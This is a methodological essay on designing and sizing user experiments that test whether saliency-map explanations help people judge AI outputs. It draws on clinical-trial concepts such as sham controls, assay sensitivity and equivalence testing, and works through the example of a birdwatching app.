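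Software treatments are the closest medical parallel to saliency maps, because patients use them on a screen and often without a therapist. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* (Lutz, Offidani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 14 trials of such treatments. Lutz works for a company that develops them. About half the trials used a sham program, which offered fake but plausible exercises, general advice on wellbeing, or a version of the real program without the parts thought to work.

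One trial tested a video game treatment for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder against a word game. The video game did better on an objective test of attention but not on clinical measures of symptoms. Lutz and colleagues point out that a sham program engaging enough to be believable may itself help patients, for instance by giving them a daily routine or distracting them from low mood.

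Boot and colleagues' argument for matching expectations carries over, but it probably matters less for accuracy than for many outcomes in psychotherapy. A depressed patient who expects to improve may report fewer symptoms, but expecting to recognise a bird does little to help someone identify its species. In the experiments with fake AI help, people's expectations rose much more than their performance. Matching expectations matters more when researchers ask people how much they trust the AI or how useful they found the map.

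### Could the experiment have found a benefit?

*Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000) gives the standard account of assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. The International Conference on Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common standards, produced this guideline, known as E10.

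When a new drug and an established one do equally well in a trial, the result doesn't show whether either worked. The same is true of a tie between two kinds of explanation. Even antidepressants that are known to be effective often fail to beat a placebo in individual trials. Patients can skip their pills, have the wrong diagnosis or recover anyway, and the outcome measure can be too crude, all of which make the groups look more alike. If a trial does find a difference, that shows it was sensitive enough to detect one.

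E10 describes two ways to support a finding of no difference. Researchers can point to earlier placebo-controlled trials in which the established drug reliably worked under similar conditions, or they can include a placebo group in the new trial. Lutz and colleagues observe that the first approach needs a strong record of placebo-controlled results. Neither saliency maps nor their alternatives have such a record, and Haag's pooled gain for feature attribution is too small and uncertain to be a dependable benchmark.

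The second approach carries over easily, but it can help only if at least one aid works. When a map ties with every other condition, including the one without an explanation, the map may be useless or the experiment may be insensitive. Careless participants, images that nearly everyone gets right, and a test set with too few AI errors could all hide a benefit.

Researchers can address this with a positive control, a group that gets something almost certain to help. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment contained one, although they did not describe it that way. Feedback during practice made people much better at predicting the AI's failures, while maps made no significant difference. The null result for maps is more informative because the feedback result shows that the same task and outcome measure could detect a large improvement. The null result does not rule out a benefit of a few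 points, which would take a more precise experiment to detect.

Colin and colleagues' husky task provides weaker reassurance about their fox task. Maps clearly helped in the husky task, so the general procedure worked, but the fox task used different images and a different classifier. Assay sensitivity is specific to each experiment, so the husky result does not guarantee that the fox task had it.

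### The purpose of the trial comes first

Freedland and colleagues wrote on behalf of an expert panel that the US National Institutes of Health convened in 2017 to reduce disputes about controls. The panel unanimously agreed that the most important consideration is whether the control fits the trial's main purpose. It distinguishes three kinds of question:

| Question | Suitable controls | Why they fit |
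|---|---|---|
| Does the treatment work at all? | No treatment, waiting list | They show what happens without it |
| Does it work better than a realistic alternative? | Usual care, another established treatment | Patients or clinics could choose them |
| How or why does it work? | Placebo, treatment with one component removed | They isolate a possible cause of the benefit |

Under the panel's model, researchers first define the study's purpose and choose the best control for it. They then ask whether anything, such as ethics or cost, prevents them from using that control. If a small change would remove the obstacle without spoiling the comparison, they make it. Otherwise, they look for another control that still answers the question, and if there is none, they reconsider the question. Finally, they accept any remaining limitations that leave the main question answerable.

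The panel rejects the idea that a stronger control always makes a better trial. It calls a control "formidable" if people improve a lot under it and "stringent" if it rules out other explanations for the result, but neither quality makes a control suitable for every purpose. A sham map, for example, is a stringent control for testing whether people use the information in a map. But it would be a poor choice for a hospital deciding whether to switch on the maps in its software, because no hospital would offer doctors sham maps as an alternative.

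A control that is too strong can also lead researchers to abandon a promising idea early. The panel therefore thinks weak controls can be appropriate in early trials and stronger ones later, when the main danger is that clinics will adopt something useless. A researcher with a new kind of saliency map could reasonably begin by testing whether it conveys any information, but it would be a mistake to present a better-than-chance result as evidence that doctors should use it.

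The purpose also determines which differences between groups count as flaws. The panel imagines one treatment with six sessions and another with ten. If clinics offer the second as ten sessions, the extra contact is part of the treatment rather than an unfair advantage, and cutting it to six would test a treatment that nobody provides. Now suppose people with a map study each image for five seconds longer than people without one. A clinic should treat the extra time as part of the map's effect and count the delay as a drawback, but for a researcher who wants to know whether the location of the highlights matters, the extra time is a rival explanation.

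Under this model, researchers could choose an easy control and then describe a purpose to match, because almost any control suits some purpose. The panel asks them to explain their choice, name the alternatives they considered and say why they rejected them. That makes a convenient choice easier to spot, especially if they publish the explanation before collecting data. The panel also based the model on expert judgement and did not test whether trials that follow it give more reliable results.

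### Ethics and natural recovery

Medical trials use active controls partly for ethical reasons, not only to improve measurement. It may be unethical to leave seriously ill patients untreated when an effective treatment exists. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* notes that, on a strict reading of the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics for doctors, an untreated control group is acceptable only for minor conditions without an effective therapy. *Control conditions for randomised trials of behavioural interventions in psychiatry* proposes choosing a control based on both the risk to patients and the treatment's stage of development.

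The ethical objections to withholding treatment in clinical trials mostly do not apply to studies of saliency maps. A volunteer who guesses ages without help loses nothing, and a doctor who reads stored scans without a map does not affect any patient's care. Researchers can therefore use unaided and prediction-only controls that would be unacceptable in many drug trials, and they have less excuse for leaving out a group without maps.

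Deception is a greater concern than withholding help. Sham maps work only if people believe they are real, and Freedland and colleagues list deception among the ethical issues that controls can raise. Researchers can explain the deception at the end of a laboratory experiment. In clinical care, however, a sham map could draw a doctor's attention away from a patient's tumour, so using one there would be very hard to justify.

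Natural recovery also has no direct equivalent in saliency map studies, because someone who cannot tell a lorikeet from a bee-eater will not learn to do so just by waiting. Many patients get better without treatment, and a clinical trial needs a control group to show how many. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an estimate that this spontaneous change accounts for 25% to 45% of the improvement after treatment, depending on the condition, with 35% for depression.

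Just as patients in a clinical trial can recover without treatment, people in a saliency map experiment can improve without a map. They get faster and often more accurate with practice, particularly if they find out whether their answers were right. If researchers compare people's first 20 answers without a map with their next 20 answers with one, they will attribute some of the improvement from practice to the map. A separate control group that answers the same number of questions and gets the same feedback removes the problem. Alternatively, the same people can work under both conditions, with half of them starting with the map.

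Regression to the mean is another familiar problem from medicine. Patients tend to join trials when their symptoms are unusually bad, so many would feel better later in any case. The same can happen when researchers pick the photographs that a small pilot group found hardest. Some will have been picked only because that group was unlucky, and the next group will do better on them without any aid. Comparing a map group with the pilot group would therefore make the map look useful even if it had no effect. A new control group tested on the same photographs would show the same improvement, so comparing the map group with it avoids this error.

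### Who can be blinded?

In a good drug trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the placebo. In *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, Locher, Gaab and Blease (2018) argue that this seems impossible in ordinary psychotherapy, because therapists know which treatment they are giving and patients can often tell which one they are getting.

Saliency map studies fall between clinical and psychological trials in how far participants can be blinded. Participants can see whether there is a map on the screen, but they need not know whether it is real or a sham. If each person sees only one kind of screen, they may not know that other kinds exist. When the same people work with and without a map, they can easily guess what the researchers hope to find.

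A believable sham is hard to make in medicine too. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* (Edmond, Turk and colleagues, 2018) mentions sham acupuncture, in which the needles barely enter the skin or go in at the wrong points. In some studies, participants could identify it with up to 83% accuracy. The paper recommends measuring what participants expect before treatment and how credible they find the treatment afterwards. Random blobs on a photograph may be even easier to recognise as meaningless, although many participants in Chu and colleagues' experiment did not seem to mind them.

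In other respects, blinding is easier than in psychotherapy trials. A computer can give everyone the same instructions, so an enthusiastic experimenter cannot encourage one group more than the other. It can also mark the answers, whereas a psychiatrist who knows which patients had therapy might rate those patients' symptoms as milder. The researchers are harder to blind, because they choose the maps, images and control conditions before the experiment begins.

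Researchers' allegiance to a treatment may strongly affect a trial's results. Locher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the advantage of psychotherapies over "placebo" therapies disappeared after adjustment for this allegiance. As in sponsored drug trials, blinding the participants cannot correct a comparison that favours one side from the start.

### Is there a "usual care" for explanations?

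Usual care is a natural control for a clinic deciding whether to adopt a treatment, even though it varies from place to place. A waiting list can serve the same purpose. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* points out that patients in the United Kingdom often face long waits for non-urgent referrals, so a waiting list there may realistically represent usual care.

The reasoning also applies to saliency maps, but the meaning of "usual" is less clear. Some AI products show only an answer, some add a score, and others, like the one Pinto and colleagues studied, already highlight the image.

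The AI's confidence score is the best candidate for a common standard for comparison, because it takes almost no effort to display and meets the same need that many saliency maps do. It is less clear whether the standard should be a product's raw score or a calibrated one.

Freedland and colleagues distinguish usual care, which is what doctors actually do, from the standard of care, which is what guidelines recommend. For example, doctors have guidelines for helping patients to stop smoking but follow them inconsistently, so a trial of a new programme can use either as its control. The standard of care is more uniform and probably harder to beat, but a typical clinic would learn less from that comparison about what adopting the programme would change.

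For saliency maps, the raw score that a product displays today corresponds to usual care. A calibrated score with a short explanation of what it means would be closer to a standard of care. A map that improves on the raw score but not on the calibrated one could still help users of the current product. The product's developers should also consider calibrating and explaining the score, which might achieve the same improvement without a map.

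### Adding more control groups

Freedland and colleagues' panel advises caution about adding a second control group to a trial. A second group costs more, exposes more patients to an experiment and can produce patterns of results that are hard to interpret. It also tempts researchers to pursue several questions at once, and the panel holds that "answering one question well is better than answering multiple questions poorly".

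The first two objections are weak when the participants are volunteers who spend a few minutes looking at photographs. Chu and colleagues ran 13 conditions in one experiment, and Yang and colleagues ran 15. Specialist doctors are harder to recruit, but they can work under several conditions in turn, as the ophthalmologists did in Djoumessi and colleagues' study. Patients cannot do this in a trial of psychotherapy, because the effects of the first treatment would carry over into the next. Doctors may also remember images or learn from the AI, but researchers can reduce this by using new images or leaving time between sessions.

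Adding groups without adding participants still makes each comparison less precise. Dividing 300 participants into five groups instead of two makes the margin of error for each comparison about 60% wider. More groups also create more chances of a false positive. Thirteen conditions form 78 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold about four pairs would appear to differ even if no aid had any effect. Choosing a few main comparisons in advance limits this problem.

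The panel's worry about confusing patterns is less convincing for studies of explanations. If a map beats a sham but does no better than the same screen without a map, the result is hard to interpret. But if the sham were the only control, the map would appear to succeed and readers would not know there was a problem.

### Are explanations treatments at all?

A deeper objection to the whole comparison with medicine is that an explanation is information, not a treatment. A drug acts on the body whether or not the patient understands it, so researchers can try to separate its chemical effect from the effect of the patient's beliefs. A saliency map works only through what people notice, understand and believe, so someone who distrusts a map and ignores it gets no benefit. Removing the influence of belief would therefore remove part of how the map works.

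It is also unclear what an explanation without its active ingredient would be. A random map gives people the false impression that the AI relied on areas it may have ignored, so it is not neutral. The neutral counterpart of information is arguably its absence, which here means showing no map.

Psychotherapy faces a similar difficulty, since it also works through communication. Locher and colleagues respond by treating a placebo as a measuring instrument that researchers must design for each treatment. By this standard, whether a sham map is suitable depends on what researchers want to isolate. Randomly placed highlights can test whether location matters, while a map of the same photograph from another model can test whether it matters that the map describes this particular AI.

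The objection is therefore strongest against sham maps. It does not affect the advice to choose a control by purpose, check what people expect and make sure that an experiment could detect a benefit, because none of this advice assumes that the map is a treatment. A map can still influence people through more than the information it contains, as Lai and Tan's experiment with randomly highlighted words showed.

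Psychotherapy researchers have also developed designs that do not need a placebo. In an additive study, one group gets a standard treatment and another gets the same treatment with a new component. A dismantling study compares a complete treatment with a version that lacks one component. Testing a screen that shows the AI's answer and confidence score against the same screen with a saliency map added is an additive study, and nobody has to be deceived. Locher and colleagues report that, in psychotherapy, meta-analyses of these designs have found little evidence that complete treatments beat partial ones. Explanations similarly produce small gains when people already have the AI's advice.

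Another design gives every group the same treatment but varies what they are told about it. Locher and colleagues describe an experiment in which two groups did the same online writing exercise. One group was told that the exercise would improve their mood in the long run, and the other was told only that mood affected how people performed in it. Negative feelings fell in the long term only in the first group. The participants were healthy, so the result may not apply to patients.

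Researchers could adapt this for saliency maps by showing two groups the same real maps. They would tell one group that the highlights mark what influenced the AI, and the other that the highlights mark parts of the photograph worth a closer look. If both groups did equally well, and better than people without maps, the maps would seem to help by directing people's eyes. If only the first group benefited, the maps would be useful partly because people understood the highlights as an explanation of the AI.

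## Which comparison should a study use, and how many participants does it need?

The right control depends on what researchers want to claim. To claim that a saliency map improves a screen, they should compare that screen with and without the map. When Nguyen and colleagues' participants checked labels for everyday photographs, individual scores varied by about 8 percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 64 people per group to detect a 4-point gain and 1,024 to detect a 1-point gain.

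### Matching the control to the claim

If researchers start from the purpose of the study, as the US expert panel on clinical trials advised, each claim leads to different controls:

| Claim | Controls | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The system helps people | Unaided people, and the AI alone | People with the system beat unaided people. If they also beat the AI alone, it is worth keeping a person involved |
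| The map adds something to the interface | The same interface without the map, including the confidence score if users would see it | People with the map do better |
| The map's content matters | A sham map, and the same interface with no map | People with the real map beat both groups |
| The map is better than another explanation | The other explanation, and no explanation | People with the map beat both groups |

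An experiment with pictures of food shows how much the results for the first two claims can differ. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked 102 people whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate. People were right 46% of the time unaided, 68% with a simulated AI's answer, and 74% with the answer and an explanation. The explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Together, the answer and explanation added 28 percentage points, of which the explanation contributed 6. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

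The 6-point gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. Only 19 people saw the answer without an explanation, and the test treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

The third claim requires two controls because a sham can have an effect of its own, as random highlights did in Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that random highlights raised accuracy by 7 points compared with showing only the AI's answer (95% interval 3 to 10), while real highlights raised it by 10 points. Researchers who used the sham as their only control would find a gain of 3 points and miss the benefit of highlighting in general.

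For the fourth claim, the comparison is fair only if both explanations get equal training, viewing time and tuning.

### Ratings and substitute tasks can mislead

Researchers often ask people which explanation they prefer, or have them predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether these shortcuts give the same results as the real task. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the plates with their true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's decision.

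In this prediction task, 62% of people preferred the similar plates to the ingredient lists. Among people who made the decision themselves, 63% preferred the lists, but when the AI was wrong, this group was right 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the similar plates. The prediction task did not reveal this difference, because people scored 64% with either explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can ignore it when they make their own decision. In a third study, they asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay more attention.

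None of these explanations was a saliency map, so the ranking may not carry over, but the distinction between the tasks still matters. Predicting an AI's answers is a reasonable test for a developer who wants to understand a model, but success at it is weak evidence that a map would help someone identify a bird.

### An example: maps in a birdwatching app

Suppose an app names the bird in a photograph and shows a confidence score, and users decide whether to accept the name. The app's makers want to know whether to add a saliency map. Their main comparison should compare people who see the name, score and map with people who see only the name and score. The main outcome measure is the percentage of names that people correctly accept or reject. The makers should publish the main comparison and outcome measure before they recruit anyone.

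Researchers can first run a small pilot without maps, as Guo and colleagues recommend, to check that participants' scores leave room for improvement. The pilot also shows how much individual scores vary, which determines how many participants the main experiment needs.

In the main experiment, each person checks 40 photographs drawn at random from a large collection. If the app is normally right 80% of the time, 32 of the names should be right and the other 8 should be mistakes the app really made. Everyone gets the same instructions and the same practice questions with feedback. A flat fee would reward people for rushing, so the makers pay a bonus for each correct decision. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) provides a framework for choosing such payments and a template for reporting them.

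The screens shown to the two groups should differ only in the map. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the control group a placeholder with the same layout. If the map appears beside the photograph, the placeholder could be a second, unmarked copy of the photograph.

A third group is a positive control, to check that the experiment can detect a useful aid. Its members see the name, the score and a field guide's note on how to tell the species from similar ones.

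Finally, the makers decide how large a gain would justify the extra clutter on the screen. They choose 4 percentage points, or between one and two more correct decisions out of 40.

### How many people per group?

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a simple rule for the number of people in each group:

n = 16 s² / d²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores and *d* is the true difference between the groups. With this many people, an experiment has an 80% chance (its "power") of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold.

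The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference, √(2s²/n). A result is significant if the observed difference is at least about 2 standard errors. For 80% of experiments to reach that level, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting *d* equal to 2.84 × √(2s²/n) and solving for *n* gives roughly 16 s²/d².

For the birdwatching app, with a spread of 8 points and a gain of 4, the rule gives 16 × 64 / 16 = 64 people per group. The table shows how the number grows for smaller differences and stricter requirements:

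| Aim, with a spread of 8 points | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference with 80% power | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Detect it with 90% power | 84 | 336 | 1,344 |
| Detect it with 80% power at a 1% threshold | 94 | 376 | 1,504 |
| Show that any difference is smaller than this | 70 | 274 | 1,096 |

Researchers can also rearrange the rule to find the smallest difference an experiment could reliably detect, d = 4s/√n. For Nguyen and colleagues' groups of about 30, this is 5.8 points. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an experiment on explanations, planned for about 53 people per group, enough to detect 4.4 points if s is 8.

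Many medical studies have few participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, and 21 purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. A study that split 16 people into two equal groups could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. *Sample Size Justification*, a textbook chapter, accepts limited resources as a reason for a small sample. Researchers who can recruit only six radiologists should still report how large an effect they could have missed.

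The spread depends on the task. It was about 11 points for some groups that checked dog breeds, and with that spread, detecting a 4-point gain takes 121 people per group. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) calculated the sample needed to repeat its comparison of six conditions on two datasets, and got 154 people for one dataset and 22,395 for the other. A calculation like this uses the differences found in an experiment, which may be small or large by chance. It is safer to start from the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

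Asking each participant more questions can reduce the spread in scores. With 30 questions and an average accuracy of 72%, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 30), or 8.2 points, which is about the spread seen for everyday photographs. Doubling the number of questions would cut this to 5.8 points and halve the number of participants needed, if they did not get tired or careless.

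### What a non-significant result means

A non-significant result does not show that a map is useless, because the experiment may have been too small to detect its benefit. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. In almost all of them, the conclusion rested only on a non-significant result.

Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether they can rule out any effect large enough to matter. They first choose a margin, such as 4 points, and then run two one-sided tests to check whether the map's benefit is below 4 points and whether it is above −4. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, they can conclude that any benefit or harm is smaller than the margin. Equivalently, they can check that the 90% confidence interval for the benefit lies entirely between −4 and 4.

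Combining this with the usual test gives four possible outcomes. The following invented results use a spread of 8 points and a margin of 4:

| People per group | Measured benefit | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.5 | −2.2 to 3.2 | −1.7 to 2.7 | No effect of 4 points or more |
| 70 | 2.5 | −0.2 to 5.2 | 0.3 to 4.7 | Undetermined |
| 70 | 5.0 | 2.3 to 7.7 | 2.8 to 7.2 | A benefit, possibly above 4 points |
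| 300 | 2.0 | 0.7 to 3.3 | 0.9 to 3.1 | A benefit, but below 4 points |

The first two results are both non-significant, but only the first gives the app's makers a good reason to leave out the map. If the map has no effect, they need 70 people per group for an 80% chance of establishing this, slightly more than the 64 needed to detect a 4-point gain. They should therefore recruit at least 70 per group, plus a few more to replace people who fail the attention checks.

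Researchers have to publish the equivalence margin before they know the results. For Nguyen and colleagues' everyday photographs, the benefit of Grad-CAM over the confidence score alone has a 90% interval of about −3.3 to 3.6 points. That would count as equivalence with a margin of 4 points but not with a margin of 3, so anyone who set the margin after seeing the interval could decide whether to report equivalence.

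Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a related test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* In their experiment, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. Each group saw highlights that overlapped the part of the curve that mattered by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They set a margin of 10 points in advance and tested whether less accurate highlights reduced people's scores by that much.

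Two of their comparisons were non-significant. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with 85% overlap than with 100%, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the result was inconclusive. Between 70% and 55% overlap, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and an equivalence test ruled out a drop of 10 points. But people with 70% overlap scored 54.4%, and guessing would give 50%, so they had little room to do worse. An equivalence test can rule out a large difference only because the task leaves no room for one.

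Baer and colleagues also show why a pilot is useful. They planned for scores to have a spread of 17.3 points, but the spread was 23.7 points in the group with fully accurate highlights, because some people worked out the AI's rule and others stayed near chance.

The app's makers might not care whether an unhelpful map is harmless or harmful, since they would leave it out either way. They could then test only whether the benefit is below 4 points. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a fuller method, three-sided testing, which checks whether an effect lies below, within or above the margins.

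### Separate groups or the same people?

Having the same people work with and without a map can greatly reduce the number of participants. Lehr's rule for this design gives the total number of people instead of the number per group. It can be written as:

N = 16 s² (1 − r) / d²

Here *r* is the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions. If *r* is 0.5, the app's makers need 32 people in total instead of 128. But if luck explains most of the variation in scores, *r* will be close to 0 and they will need 64. Those 64 people each answer twice as many questions, so the experiment requires as many answers as one with separate groups.

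The disadvantage is carry-over. A map might teach people that the app often confuses two species with similar wings, and they would still know this after the map disappeared. This would raise their scores without the map and make its benefit look too small. People also improve with practice. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, the errors of people who never saw an explanation were 11% smaller in the test than during practice.

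Having half the participants start with the map balances the effect of practice, but those participants still carry what they learned from the map into the session without it. *CoAX* (2026) avoided this by never putting the condition without explanations second. Practice can then favour the explanations, because the second session only includes conditions with them. Comparing only the first sessions avoids both problems but requires more participants.

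Separate groups are therefore better for the birdwatching app, where participants are easy to recruit and a map could change how they see later photographs. Using the same people in every condition makes more sense when the participants are specialists who are hard to recruit.

### Testing several comparisons

Researchers who make several comparisons can limit false positives by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, each must meet a 1% threshold, and detecting a 4-point gain takes 94 people per group instead of 64.

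Baer and colleagues did not correct their five comparisons for multiple testing because each answered a distinct question. This is reasonable if researchers report every answer separately, but not if they would declare success whenever any of the five was significant. The app's makers have a single main comparison, so they need no correction, but they should present any other comparisons as exploratory.

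*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI. At that threshold, the app's makers would need more people, about 107 per group. According to the guidelines, testing an interaction takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect. To find out whether a map's benefit changes by 4 points when people can see the confidence score, the makers would need a two-by-two design with 128 people in each of the four groups.

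### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

Suppose that the map simply makes users of the app readier to accept any name:

| Invented numbers | Right names accepted | Wrong names accepted | Accuracy if the app is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the map | 80% | 40% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| With the map | 90% | 57% | 80.6% | 66.5% |

The map passes the makers' 4-point test when the app is right 80% of the time, but it would do harm if the app were right half the time. Telling users that the app is usually right might have worked as well as the map.

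To tell readier acceptance from better judgement, researchers can borrow two measures from signal detection theory, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) did in an experiment with text. Let *H* be the share of right names that people accept, *F* the share of wrong names they accept, and *Z* the function that converts a share into a position on a bell curve:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

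Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish right names from wrong ones, and a lower criterion means they accept names more readily. In the invented example, sensitivity is about 1.1 with or without the map, but the criterion falls from −0.29 to −0.73 with it, so the whole gain comes from people accepting names more readily.

Researchers should report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, and state the proportion of each. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, explanations that showed similar plates led to better decisions when the AI was wrong, while explanations that listed ingredients led to slightly better decisions when it was right (81% against 78%). At those rates, showing similar plates would lead to better decisions overall only if the AI was right less than about 83% of the time.

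Each person sees only 8 wrong names, so the app's makers will measure accuracy on wrong names less precisely than overall accuracy. Even if every answer is independent, 70 people per group give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for the difference on wrong names. Showing more mistakes would make this estimate more precise, but participants might then trust the app less than its real users do. Reweighting the results afterwards would not correct for that change in behaviour.

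Researchers also cannot tell from final answers alone whether people who accepted a wrong name followed the AI or made the same mistake on their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when people start with the right answer and switch to the AI's wrong one. This requires asking participants for an answer before showing them the AI's. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 did this. But committing to an answer first can make people think harder about the AI's advice, so if users of the app see the suggested name straight away, participants in the main experiment should too.

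### Reporting the result

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user studies, found that many had methodological weaknesses and called for standard reporting guidelines. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes such guidelines for experiments on how AI affects people, although nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies more reliable. It recommends naming the comparison in the title and stating each finding with its population, task, control, effect size and interval.

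For the app, such a statement might read: "Among adults checking 40 bird identifications, of which 80% were right, adding a saliency map to the name and confidence score changed accuracy by 0.5 points (90% interval −1.7 to 2.7)." A reader can see that the control group saw the AI's confidence score, that the experiment ruled out a gain of 4 points, and that the result may not apply to ornithologists or to an app that makes more mistakes.
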